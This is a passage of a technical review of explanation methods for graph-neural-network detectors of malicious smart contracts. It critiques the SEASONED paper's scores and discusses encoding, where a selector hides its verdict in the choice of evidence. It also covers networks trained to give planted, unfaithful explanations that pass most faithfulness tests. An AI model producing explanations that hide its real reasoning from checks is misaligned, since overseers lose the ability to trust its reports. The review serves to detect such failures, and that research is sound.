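PS and PN are separate averages, so they leave open whether the same explanations pass both tests. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, instead start from the joint probability that an explanation is both sufficient and necessary. Their explainer, NSEG, tries to maximize a lower bound on it:

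joint probability ≥ PS + PN − 1

For the five contracts, the bound is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, which equals the true share of explanations that are both sufficient and necessary, two in five. The bound is exact here because no explanation fails both tests. If the explanation for contract 2 failed both and the one for contract 4 passed both, PS and PN would stay the same, but the true share would be three in five.

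NSEG also tests necessity more broadly than CF², which considers only one alternative to S, the remainder. Cai and colleagues treat any other selection of edges as an alternative, and NSEG averages the detector's response over random variations on the remainder. It can select node features, such as the type of atom, as well as edges. In one of their examples, a network gives a molecule's explanation a 93% probability of being mutagenic. This falls to 41% when the edges are altered, 38% when the features are, and 44% when both are. If NSEG's average were the mean of these three results, 41%, the lower bound would be 0.93 − 0.41 = 0.52.

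Cai and colleagues criticize CF² for making the user choose the weight α, which balances sufficiency against necessity. NSEG avoids this choice only by giving the two equal weight in the bound it maximizes, and the user still has to choose how heavily to penalize size. Cai and colleagues used edge penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01, depending on the dataset. Their comparison with CF² gave mixed results on a combined score equivalent to F_NS. For molecules, NSEG reached 98.6% and CF² 97.9%. On graphs made from photographs of scenes, NSEG reached 79% and CF² 64%, but the older GNNExplainer reached 93%. On the graphs with rings, CF² was slightly ahead, 43% to 39%.

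Those last scores are surprisingly low. Tan and colleagues had reported a PN of 100% for CF² on graphs built by the same recipe, whereas Cai and colleagues measured 29%. On the graphs with houses, PN was higher in the later paper (99%, up from 77%), but PS was lower (28%, down from 68%). Both teams explained three-layer networks of the same type and kept edges with weights above 0.5, but each team trained its own network. The networks may have learned different rules, or the teams may have explained different nodes. Either way, a PN from one paper is a poor guide to how the same explainer will perform on another detector.

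Scores also depend on whether they are measured before or after the edge weights are cut at 0.5 to give a definite selection. Before the cut, the network can process an edge at, say, 30% of its normal strength, although no real graph contains such an edge. On the graphs with rings, NSEG's combined score was 100% with weighted edges and 39% after the cut. Scores for explanations that an analyst will see should come from the graph after the cut.

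### What the scores show about SEASONED

*SEASONED* compares its explanations with those of four post hoc explainers, including CF² and NSEG:

| Method | PS | PN | Average size of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.85 | 0.54 | 714.3 |
| PGExplainer | 0.89 | 0.77 | 662.0 |
| CF² | 0.96 | 1.0 | 571.8 |
| NSEG | 0.98 | 0.97 | 492.2 |
| *SEASONED* | 0.96 | 1.0 | 646.9 |

The paper describes its system as outperforming the post hoc explainers, but CF² has the same PS and PN with explanations that are 12% smaller. NSEG has a slightly higher PS, a slightly lower PN and explanations that are 24% smaller. The system does outperform GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which aim only for sufficiency.

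The paper also calls the PN of CF² and NSEG "limited", although its own table lists them as 1.0 and 0.97. It describes its own results as "more balanced", but the gap between PS and PN is 0.04 for SCFED and 0.01 for NSEG. The paper acknowledges that its explanations are not the smallest and argues that S also has to help with detection. That may justify some extra size, but it doesn't make them better as explanations.

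The differences in PS and PN among the three best methods are too small to matter much. The dataset contains 359 exploiter contracts, so a difference of 0.02 is about seven contracts and 0.03 is about eleven. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

These calculations assume that the scores cover only the exploiter contracts, which the paper doesn't specify but its numbers imply. Of the 1,555 contracts in the dataset, 1,196 are benign. SCFED learns not to change its classification of these when S is removed, so if the scores included them and SCFED worked as intended, PN could not exceed about 0.23. The paper also doesn't specify whether size means nodes or edges. Tan and colleagues counted edges, but the paper's case study counts nodes.

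The methods also probably explain different classifiers. SCFED explains its own classifications, while the post hoc explainers need a finished classifier, presumably the ordinary network with the same type of encoder, though the paper doesn't identify it. SCFED has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on its own S and R, and one of its losses directly rewards the outcomes that PS and PN count. CF² matched its scores without being able to change the classifier, so on these measures joint training did not produce better explanations than a good post hoc method.

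The paper also tested versions of SCFED with one loss removed:

| Version | PS | PN | Average size of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.96 | 1.0 | 646.9 |
| Without the counterfactual loss | 0.84 | 0.15 | 421.7 |
| Without the sparsity loss | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1,150.6 |
| Without the mutual information loss | 0.94 | 0.99 | 688.4 |

The counterfactual loss has by far the largest effect on necessity. Without it, the detector usually gives S the original verdict, but it also gives the remainder, R, that verdict in 85% of cases. Adding the loss makes S about 50% larger and raises PN to 1.0. S may now include the evidence that was previously in R, or the detector may have learned to ignore that evidence, and PN would be the same either way. In a separate test, PS and PN were stable as long as the weight on this loss was at least 0.4.

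Without the sparsity loss, PN falls to 0.74, even though S is nearly twice as large. A larger S leaves less in R, so one would expect the verdict on R to change more often. The text doesn't explain the drop and mistakenly describes this version as having relatively high values of both PS and PN.

The paper reports no baseline that randomly selects the same number of edges as SCFED, which would have been a useful comparison. If random selection had a PS of 0.9, for example, then most of SCFED's 0.96 would reflect the size of S and not the choice of edges.

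### Deletion and unfamiliar inputs

All these scores assume that the detector responds sensibly to incomplete graphs. If a detector trained only on complete graphs changes its verdict when S is deleted, the reason may be that S was important or that R no longer resembles anything in the training data. This out-of-distribution objection to deletion tests applies equally to images whose important pixels are covered by a black patch.

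Retraining the model on incomplete inputs is one possible remedy. ROAR, a 2019 method by Sara Hooker and colleagues, removes the parts that an explainer marks as important from the training data and trains a new model on the rest. The new model is used to incomplete inputs, but if an explainer always cuts a cat-shaped hole in pictures of cats, the model can recognize a cat from the hole. ROAR also requires training a new model for every explainer. Another method, R-Fidelity, keeps the original model and deletes only a random part of S or R, so that the input changes less.

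F-Fidelity, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, combines these ideas. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share β. Because the parts are chosen at random, which ones are missing carries no information about the class, and the same copy can be used for every explainer. The test then removes random parts of S or R, but never more than was removed in training.

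For example, suppose a graph has 2,000 edges, 650 of them in S, and β is 10%, so the test can delete at most 200 edges. It would normally delete half of S, or 325 edges, but because of the limit it deletes 200 chosen at random from S. It repeats this with other random choices and averages the results, then does the same for R, again deleting 200 edges each time. If S contains the important edges, deleting edges from S should reduce the copy's accuracy much more than deleting edges from R.

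To compare the scoring methods, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct ranking they knew, so they took explanations from established methods and replaced a growing share of each with random noise, from none to all of it. A sound score should rank explanations with less noise higher. The table shows the results for a standard image classifier when the test deleted the parts marked as important. A value of −1 means the ranking was correct, and +1 means it was exactly backwards.

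| Scoring method | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs. The methods SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produced the original explanations. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary deletion generally ranked the noisier explanations above the cleaner ones. F-Fidelity came closer to the correct ranking but did not fully recover it either.

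How serious the problem is depends on the data and the test. On images, all four methods ranked the explanations correctly when the test kept the important parts and deleted the rest. On boiler sensor data, deleting the important parts worked well but keeping them did not. On text, ordinary deletion was about as good as F-Fidelity, apparently because the models were robust to missing words. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest checking how quickly a model's accuracy falls as random parts of the input are deleted, and using the simpler scores if it falls slowly.

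The objection is weaker for SCFED, which trains on incomplete graphs. But those graphs come from its own cuts rather than random ones, so the shape of the cut could itself carry information about the class, as with ROAR. The objection applies fully to the post hoc explainers in the comparison if their classifier trained only on complete graphs. Some of the variation in their PN scores could then come from testing the classifier on a kind of graph it wasn't trained on.

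F-Fidelity is mainly useful for comparing explainers. It would not replace PS and PN for an analyst, because it scores an explanation with a copy of the model, which may respond differently from the detector that raised the alert. It also deletes only part of S. In the example above, 450 of the 650 edges remain, so the test can't establish whether the verdict would stay the same without S.

The test might also show whether S is larger than it needs to be. Suppose 100 edges in a graph matter equally and the others don't matter. An explainer ranks the edges correctly, and the test deletes half of the s highest-ranked edges, but never more than 50. At s = 60, it deletes 30 important edges. At s = 100, it deletes 50. At s = 200, it still deletes 50 edges, but only about 25 of them are important. The effect on accuracy therefore peaks at s = 100, the true size of the explanation. Zheng and colleagues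 prove a version of this result under idealized assumptions. SCFED already scores every edge, so researchers could apply the same test to see whether its classifications depend on far fewer edges than the average S contains.

### Comparing S with the attack code

A more direct check is whether S contains the code that carries out the attack. Attackers rarely publish their source code, so *SEASONED* uses security researchers' reconstruction of the Harvest Finance attack and marks the attack code by hand. The compiled contract becomes a graph of 1,602 nodes, 1,016 of which belong to the attack. SCFED flagged the contract and selected a factual subgraph of 1,272 nodes, including all 1,016 attack nodes.

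Recall is therefore 100%, and precision is 1,016 / 1,272, or about 80%. An explainer could also achieve 100% recall by selecting everything, so precision has to be compared with what that would give:

| Selection | Nodes selected | Attack nodes included | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFED's factual subgraph | 1,272 | 1,016 | 100% | 80% |
| The whole graph | 1,602 | 1,016 | 100% | 63% |
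| 1,272 nodes at random | 1,272 | about 807 | 79% | 63% |

SCFED did much better than chance, since a random selection of the same size would miss about 209 attack nodes. But it left out only 330 of the 586 nodes unrelated to the attack, so the explanation still covers 79% of the program.

Counting nodes also makes high recall easier to achieve, because SCFED selects edges and a node counts as part of S if even one of its edges is there. If every node had three edges, a random half of the edges would touch 87.5% of the nodes. Some attack nodes counted as part of S may have most of their connections in R. The share of attack-related edges in S would be a stricter measure, but the paper doesn't report it.

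The paper also compares S with what happened on the blockchain. Three example paths in S contain similar sequences with many jumps that do not appear in R. These sequences match the repeated flash loans and token swaps in the real attack. This makes the explanation more credible, but the evidence comes from one contract, which security researchers wrote to reproduce a known attack. The paper doesn't specify whether the original Harvest contract was in the training data. If it was, SCFED's task may have been easier than it would be with a new attack.

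Statistics for the whole dataset cover more contracts but are less informative about any one explanation. The paper compares the factual subgraphs of exploiter and benign contracts:

| Feature of S | Exploiter contracts | Benign contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Control edges | 34% | 19% |
| Data edges | 60% | 68% |
| Effect edges | 6% | 13% |
| Average path length | 10.52 | 3.61 |

The paper concludes that exploiter contracts rely more on long paths and jumps, while benign contracts rely more on memory operations. The edges and path lengths fit this description, but the instruction counts fit it less clearly. Jump destinations (JUMPDEST) make up 9% of the instructions in the exploiters' subgraphs and are not among the five most common instructions in the benign ones. But conditional jumps (JUMPI) make up 7% of the instructions in the benign subgraphs and only 5% in the exploiters'.

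The comparison also leaves out R. If exploiter contracts contain more jumps throughout, any large piece of them will too, and the statistics will reflect the contracts rather than SCFED's choice of edges. Comparing S with R within the same contracts would separate these two effects. Even then, a high share of jumps would show only that SCFED tends to select jumps, not that the jumps are harmful. An ordinary program with long, complicated control flow might look suspicious for the same reason.

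### Whether people can use the explanations

The scores so far measure the detector and the program, and a person could still find the explanation useless. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about altered images, which researchers usually judge by image quality and by how little has changed. But a poor image that reveals a classifier's dependence on the background is more useful than a perfect one that doesn't. The smallest change can also be the hardest to understand. If a face is borderline between "smiling" and "serious", a faint adjustment to many unrelated pixels may change the classification. A clear change to the mouth would be larger but easier to interpret.

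Bender and colleagues propose judging an explanation by whether it reflects the model's general behaviour, whether its reader can understand it, and whether it provides enough information to act on. They call the last property "sufficiency", which is unrelated to PS, and pursue it by generating several different counterfactuals for each image. In one example, a classifier stops labelling a person blond when the hair becomes darker, but also when the person gains a beard. The hair counterfactual alone would not have revealed that the classifier depends on beards. SCFED offers only one division of each contract, so an analyst has no alternatives to compare. Bender and colleagues also test whether explanations are useful for repairing a classifier. They report that their counterfactuals helped to repair one that relied on misleading features, which raised its accuracy.

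Simulatability, a more general measure of understanding, is how well someone can predict a model's output on a new input after seeing its explanations. In a controlled study, researchers would randomly assign some participants to see explanations and others to see only verdicts, then ask both groups to predict the verdicts on the same new inputs. If the first group is right 75% of the time and the second 65%, the explanations raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. The new inputs must differ from the counterfactuals participants have already seen, because they would already know the verdicts on those. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured something similar for prose explanations, but their predictors were language models, so their results don't show how much people would learn.

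PS and PN can both be perfect even when simulatability is poor. Suppose S consists of routines A and B. One detector flags any contract that contains either routine, and another flags only contracts that contain both. For a contract with both routines, each detector would flag S and pass R, so PS and PN would both be 1. But if the attacker removed A, the first detector would still flag the contract and the second would not. An analyst who saw only S could not predict whether removing A would change the classification. To find out, the analyst would have to remove the routines one at a time and rerun the detector.

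An analyst judging an alert has to decide whether the flagged contract really is malicious, which is a different task from predicting the detector's output. A persuasive explanation could make a false alarm more convincing, so a study of this task would need false alarms as well as correct alerts. SCFED had a precision of 1.0 on the paper's ordinary test data, so the researchers would have to find false alarms elsewhere. They would also need a control group of analysts who saw a random part of each contract, the same size as S, to check that any benefit came from SCFED's selection and not from having less code to read.

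*SEASONED* predicts that its explanations will help experts analyse the core logic of an attack, but it reports no user study. It supports the prediction with the Harvest case and pictures of two small contracts. For Harvest, an analyst who read only S would examine 1,272 instructions instead of 1,602, about a fifth fewer. The long paths in S might help the analyst follow the attack, but the paper did not measure whether they make the analysis faster or more accurate.

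## How a detector can score well with a misleading explanation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its decision. PS and PN don't measure this directly. A detector can score perfectly on both even if its factual subgraph contains none of the code that triggered the detection.

*SEASONED* argues that post hoc explainers may produce inaccurate explanations because they are not trained jointly with the detector. The usual argument for joint training concerns a model in which a selector picks a small part of the input and a predictor classifies the input from that part alone. Whatever the predictor used must therefore be in the selected part. Training rewards small selections that lead to correct classifications, so the selector should learn to find the real evidence.

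The argument needs four premises:

- The predictor receives only the selected part.
- The selector finds evidence but does not classify the input itself.
- The predictor responds to what the selected part contains, not to the fact that the selector chose it.
- The smallest part that produces the verdict is also the reason for it.

SCFED fails the first premise by design, because its verdict also uses the whole graph. Joint training doesn't guarantee the other three. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that the selector has to process the whole input to make its choice, so it can pick a class first and then choose a passage that will make the predictor agree. In that case, "select, then predict" becomes "predict, select, predict", and the hidden first prediction decides the class.

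### Verdicts hidden in the choice of evidence

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call this failure encoding. The choice of what to show reveals the verdict, but the content shown does not justify it. Their clearest example uses L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together. When the selector could show the predictor only one of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still classified 96.0% of the images correctly.

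One pixel is not enough to recognize a digit. The selector had recognized the digit from the full image and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose, and the predictor had learned which digit each position stood for. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours this. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes larger selections, then the optimal solution never shows the predictor more than one feature.

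EVAL-X, a separate model used to detect encoding, is trained to classify images from random subsets of pixels. It is never trained on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn the code.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's pixels were nearly useless as evidence. BASE-X, a jointly trained method the researchers built for comparison, signalled some 1s and 7s by showing few or no pixels. INVASE seems to have scored low for a different reason, since it mostly showed the same pixels for every digit.

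The problem also appeared when the task was to recognize an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where about half the patients had one. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

A partial form of encoding is harder to notice. In one simulated dataset, the sign of one feature determines whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. The selector can use the sign to choose the relevant group, then show that group without the deciding feature. The predictor can infer the sign from which group it receives. Across three such datasets, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X showed the deciding feature only 24% to 62% of the time. In a contract, the deciding feature might be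 a check on who may call a routine. An explanation could show the routine but not that the check is missing or faulty, which is what makes the routine dangerous.

### Training without a private code

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way as EVAL-X: each feature has an even chance of being hidden, regardless of what the selector would choose. The selector then learns to find small subsets of features on which this predictor does well. A selector that showed one arbitrary pixel would gain nothing, because the predictor never learns to link the selector's choices to a class. In the simulated data, REAL-X showed the deciding feature every time, but in one of those datasets 10.7% of the features it showed were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

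In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) object that REAL-X's predictor has to work with any subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with every feature added. They keep joint training but change how the model hides a feature. Most earlier methods replace hidden features with a fixed value, usually zero, which can itself become a signal. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector could hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor could learn that zero means "warm". The predictions would be perfect, but on warm days the explanation would omit the only feature that matters.

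Hide&Seek replaces hidden values with random draws from the same feature's values in the data. It also hides features by degrees:

z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

Here x is the real value, x̂ is the random draw, and m is a weight between 0 and 1 set by the selector. If the temperature is 30°C, the draw is 10°C and m is 0.8, the predictor receives 26°C. If m is zero, it receives 10°C, which looks like an ordinary reading but contains no information about the real one. During training, the penalty on large selections starts at zero and grows with the square of the time elapsed, so the model learns to classify before it learns to select less.

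This protection is complete only if the random values also fit the features that remain visible. Hide&Seek draws each feature independently, so it might combine a July date with freezing weather. A predictor that had learned which combinations are normal could detect the replacement. Ellinson and colleagues consider this much harder to exploit than a fixed blank, and they found no such leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. SCFED currently scores S with the rest of the graph missing, so the detector can use the shape of the cut as a signal. The closest equivalent to Hide&Seek's method would be to fill the space left by R with edges from other contracts before scoring S.

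### A case that SCFED's losses allow

A small invented example shows how encoding could arise in SCFED. Every graph contains a harmless edge h, perhaps from start-up code that the compiler adds to each program, and three other ordinary edges. Malicious graphs also contain a three-edge motif that carries out the attack.

When the motif is present, the selector puts only h into S. When it is absent, the selector puts one of the other ordinary edges into S. The encoder and final layer learn these scores:

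| Graph | Whole graph | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.98 | 0.98 (h alone) | 0.02 (motif and ordinary edges) |
| Benign | 0.02 | 0.02 (one ordinary edge) | 0.02 (h and two ordinary edges) |

The detector classifies every graph correctly. For malicious graphs, it classifies S alone as malicious but not R, so PS and PN are both 1. S averages one edge, which is smaller than the motif. Yet S contains none of the motif, which is the only difference between malicious and benign graphs. Deleting only the motif from a malicious graph would leave an ordinary benign graph, and the detector would classify it as benign.

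SCFED's losses don't favour an honest explanation over a misleading one. If an honest selector put the motif into S and produced the same scores, the classification loss would be the same, and so would the counterfactual loss, at about 0.02 for each malicious graph. The printed sparsity loss could also be the same, since it doesn't count the edges in S. A corrected version that penalized the number of edges would be lower for h than for the motif.

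The mutual information loss, which penalises information shared between the embeddings of S and the whole graph, could also favour encoding. Real attacks differ from one another, so an accurate S would reflect some of those differences. A selector that showed the same harmless edge for every attack would reveal only the class, so it could incur a lower loss.

The losses allow this, but nobody has observed it in SCFED. The architecture makes the extreme version difficult in a large contract. An edge's score reflects only instructions up to two edges from its endpoints, so h could signal the motif only if the two were close together. The same encoder would also have to score h as malicious when isolated and harmless when ordinary code surrounds it. In the Harvest case, S contained every instruction the researchers had marked as part of the attack, which is the opposite of this example. But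 this is only one contract, and a large S that contains the attack code could still get its high score from the shape of the cut.

### Planted explanations and the tests that miss them

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several self-explaining graph neural networks in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) later showed in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that the explanations these networks give can be completely unfaithful.

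In Azzolin and colleagues' simplest example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The predictor can then classify the graph from that node's colour alone. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations of this kind. SCFED is not one of the five, and its counterfactual loss is different, so the proof does not establish whether SCFED can do the same.

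They then trained networks to give such explanations deliberately, by adding a loss that rewarded the selector for choosing irrelevant nodes. For example, the planted explanations were background pixels for handwritten digits and punctuation marks for sentences. In 11 of 12 combinations of design and dataset, the network's explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 of at least 92%. Accuracy barely fell, with one design, GSAT, going from 80.6% to 79.6% on molecules. Someone could use the same method to conceal that a model used a protected attribute.

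The researchers knew the planted explanations were unfaithful, so they could test whether existing measures would reject them. This table shows the share that each measure rejected, as a range over three network designs, where higher is better.

| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything except the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
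| Delete the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Swap in the rest of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The first two rows use tests of the same kind as PS and PN. On molecules, deleting the explanation exposed almost no false explanations. EST, the researchers' own measure, checks whether the explanation remains sufficient under several kinds of change to the rest of the graph. It did best or nearly best throughout, but still missed about half the false explanations on coloured nodes.

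These networks had been trained to give misleading explanations, but Azzolin and colleagues report that unfaithful explanations of this kind can also arise in ordinary training. The problem in the toy case could therefore occur in practice, though they don't estimate how likely SCFED is to behave this way.

### When the smallest sufficient part is not the reason

An explanation can mislead even when the predictor's output depends on its content. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as the smallest part of a graph that gets the same classification as the whole graph. They prove that several common training objectives reach their minimum exactly when the explanations are trivial, provided that the model is perfectly accurate and its selector fully includes or excludes each part of the graph.

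The paper also proves that a trivial explanation can have zero faithfulness. Suppose a detector flags any graph with at least one edge, and the input is a triangle. Any one edge is enough for the verdict, so it is a trivial explanation. But if that edge is deleted, two others remain and the detector still flags the graph. No change to the chosen edge can alter the verdict, so its necessity is zero. Its faithfulness is therefore also zero, because the paper measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

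Detectors with different rules can also give the same trivial explanation. Another detector might flag a graph only if every node has an edge. For the triangle, a single edge is again the smallest part that gets flagged. The two detectors would classify a triangle with an extra unconnected node differently, but an analyst couldn't tell this from their explanations.

SCFED's counterfactual loss guards against the zero-necessity failure. It would penalize a remainder that still looked malicious, which pushes the selector toward putting all three edges of the triangle into S. The loss does not guard against encoding, because in that case the remainder already scores as harmless.

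For some tasks, trivial explanations are what an analyst needs. If a graph is positive whenever it contains a certain motif, the smallest sufficient part is the motif, and adding other edges cannot change the correct label. This is only partly true of malicious code. A routine that moves funds may be an attack in one program but harmless in another that checks who is calling, so adding code can change the correct label.

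### What S shows for a false alarm

Two features of SCFED matter most when the detector is wrong. Its counterfactual loss uses the true label instead of the detector's prediction, and its final score averages the scores of S and the whole graph. If the detector wrongly flags a benign contract during training, the counterfactual loss lowers the scores of both S and R, so it does not train the selector to put the cause of the mistake into S.

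In use there are no labels, and the selector applies whatever habits it has learned. S can then mean quite different things for the same false alarm:

| Whole graph | S | R | Final score | Where the cause seems to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | In S |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.59 | In R |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.59 | In a combination that the cut has split |

The detector flags all three contracts, but only the first contract's S shows code that the detector itself scores as malicious. Even there, the content of S could be irrelevant because of encoding. In the other two cases, an analyst who studied S to find the cause of the alarm would be reading code that the detector scores as harmless.

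The reverse can happen with a missed attack. If the whole graph scores 0.05 and S scores 0.90, the final score is 0.41 and the detector passes the contract. It would then report S alongside that verdict, even though S is evidence of an attack.

*SEASONED* defines the detector's output as S, R and the verdict. Also reporting the scores of S, R and the whole graph would let an analyst distinguish these cases with little extra computation. SCFED already computes the first two, and applying its final layer to the whole graph's embedding would give the third. But a high score for S would not show that the alarm was justified. The selector has learned to find code that resembles attacks, and in a harmless contract it may find the most suspicious-looking part, which an analyst could easily mistake for confirmation.

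### Checks that would expose encoding

The easiest check is to look for the contents of S in benign contracts. In the toy case, every benign contract contains h, so h cannot be what distinguishes an attack. If the same common fragments make up most of S for many different attacks, the selector may be using them as a signal. Common code in S does not by itself prove encoding, because a real attack may combine ordinary steps in an unusual way.

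Researchers could also keep S in place and delete parts of R from the whole graph. PS deletes all of R at once, which produces the fragment that SCFED has learned to recognize. Deleting only the motif would leave h among ordinary edges, and the toy detector would change its verdict. This would show that the verdict depended on something in R. Conversely, researchers could copy S into a benign contract and run the complete detector on it. The detector should flag the contract if S is the motif, but probably not if S is h. However, copying can create unnatural graphs, and the swap test's poor results on two of the four datasets are a reason not to rely on it alone.

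A separate judge, trained like EVAL-X on random parts of graphs, would test the content of S more directly. Suppose the judge is trained on equal numbers of benign and malicious toy graphs, keeping each edge half the time. A benign graph has four edges, so h is left alone in 1 of 16 cases, while a malicious graph has seven, so h is left alone in 1 of 128. The judge would learn that h alone comes from a malicious graph only one time in nine, so it would not flag S. It would flag the complete motif, which only malicious graphs contain. Retraining a model, as ROAR does, would not work because the new model could learn the code too.

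For real contracts, the judge would need training on connected subgraphs of many sizes, because a random half of 2,000 edges looks nothing like SCFED's subgraphs. Even a good judge may not rank explanations correctly. In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli and colleagues (2024) say an explanation is encoding if knowing which parts the selector chose helps predict the label even when the contents of those parts are already known. They prove that neither EVAL-X nor ROAR always ranks explanations without encoding above those with it, and they propose a score, STRIPE-X, that does. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment, even though they had prompted the model to avoid encoding.

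The most conclusive check would be to retrain SCFED on contracts whose labels have a known cause. Researchers could insert the same artificial motif into some benign contracts, label only those as malicious, and measure how much of the motif ends up in S. They would have to repeat this from several random starting points, because SCFED might learn to select the motif in one training run and to use the code in another.

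## Why explanations might improve the detector that makes them

An explanation that passed all these checks would show an analyst what the detector relies on, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the detector. *SEASONED* claims that its explanations do both. A malicious contract mixes attack code with ordinary code. The factual subgraph S isolates the attack code, so a detector that learns from S learns from less noisy data. This should make the detector harder to fool with irrelevant code, better at recognising new attacks that use the same logic, and able to learn from fewer labelled examples.

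The same idea applies to text classifiers that pick out a passage and use it to classify the whole text. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) examined whether this makes them harder to fool and reported no known earlier work that had measured it.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument depends on contracts containing a lot of code unrelated to the attack. In the Harvest contract, 1,016 of the 1,602 instructions belonged to the attack, so a perfect explanation could have removed only 37% of the graph. The relevant facts also may not be in any one part of the program. If a routine is dangerous only because the program never checks who is calling, the missing check has no edges that S could include, and the detector has to examine the rest of the program to determine that the check is missing.

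S must also isolate the attack code, even after the attacker disguises the contract. A selector that encodes the verdict in its choice of edges fails to do this from the start, but one that doesn't can also fail. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, note that small changes to a graph's structure can greatly alter its explanation. Their system guarantees a consistent explanation if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of edges, but SCFED offers no such guarantee.

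An explanation can change even when the verdict stays the same. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) found that an attack could make text classifiers select different passages as explanations without changing their predictions. Training the classifiers to resist attacks on their predictions did not make their explanations significantly more robust.

The claim about labels has a further difficulty, because the selector S has to learn what is relevant from the same labels as the classifier. With 20 labelled contracts, S adds no facts about which code is malicious. The explanation losses add only the assumption that a small part of each contract determines its label. If this is true, it rules out many patterns that happen to fit the 20 examples, so training can succeed with less data, but if it is false, the right pattern may be ruled out too.

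For even a perfect S to help, learning from it has to reduce the effect of noise on the verdict. SCFED averages S with the whole graph, so irrelevant code still affects the verdict. Suppose S scores 0.95. If padding lowers the whole graph's score from 0.95 to 0.2, the final score is about 0.69 and the detector still flags the contract. If padding lowers the whole graph's score to 0.02, the final score is 0.38 and the contract passes.

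The detector could also resist padding and learn from few labels by relying on a stable cue that has nothing to do with attacks. Suppose one compiler version produced all the malicious contracts in the training data, and that compiler adds a short routine that the benign contracts lack. An S containing only this routine would be small, and the detector could learn it from a handful of examples. Padding wouldn't remove the routine, but an attacker could evade the detector by changing compilers. This is a realistic concern for *SEASONED*, which took its malicious contracts from databases of attacks and its benign ones from a separate dataset by Forta, the maker of another detector. The two groups may differ in ways unrelated to attacks.

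### Mutual information and the bottleneck

*SEASONED* supports its argument with information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, write it as

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain X is, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If X is a fair coin toss, H(X) is 1 bit. If Z is an exact record of the toss, no uncertainty remains and I(X; Z) is 1 bit. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, I(X; Z) is about 0.53 bits, and if Z is an unrelated toss, I(X; Z) is zero.

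In *Graph Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020) use this measure to define a good representation, one that keeps what is needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. For a representation Z of the data D with label Y, training minimizes

−I(Y; Z) + β · I(D; Z)

Suppose a toy contract consists of two independent fair bits. One records whether it contains an attack, which is also its label, and the other records a compiler setting. A representation can keep either bit, both or neither:

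| What Z keeps | I(Y; Z) | I(D; Z) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Attack bit | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compiler bit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower is better, so at β = 0.5 the best representation keeps only the attack bit. At β = 1.5 the penalty is too strong, so the best representation is empty.

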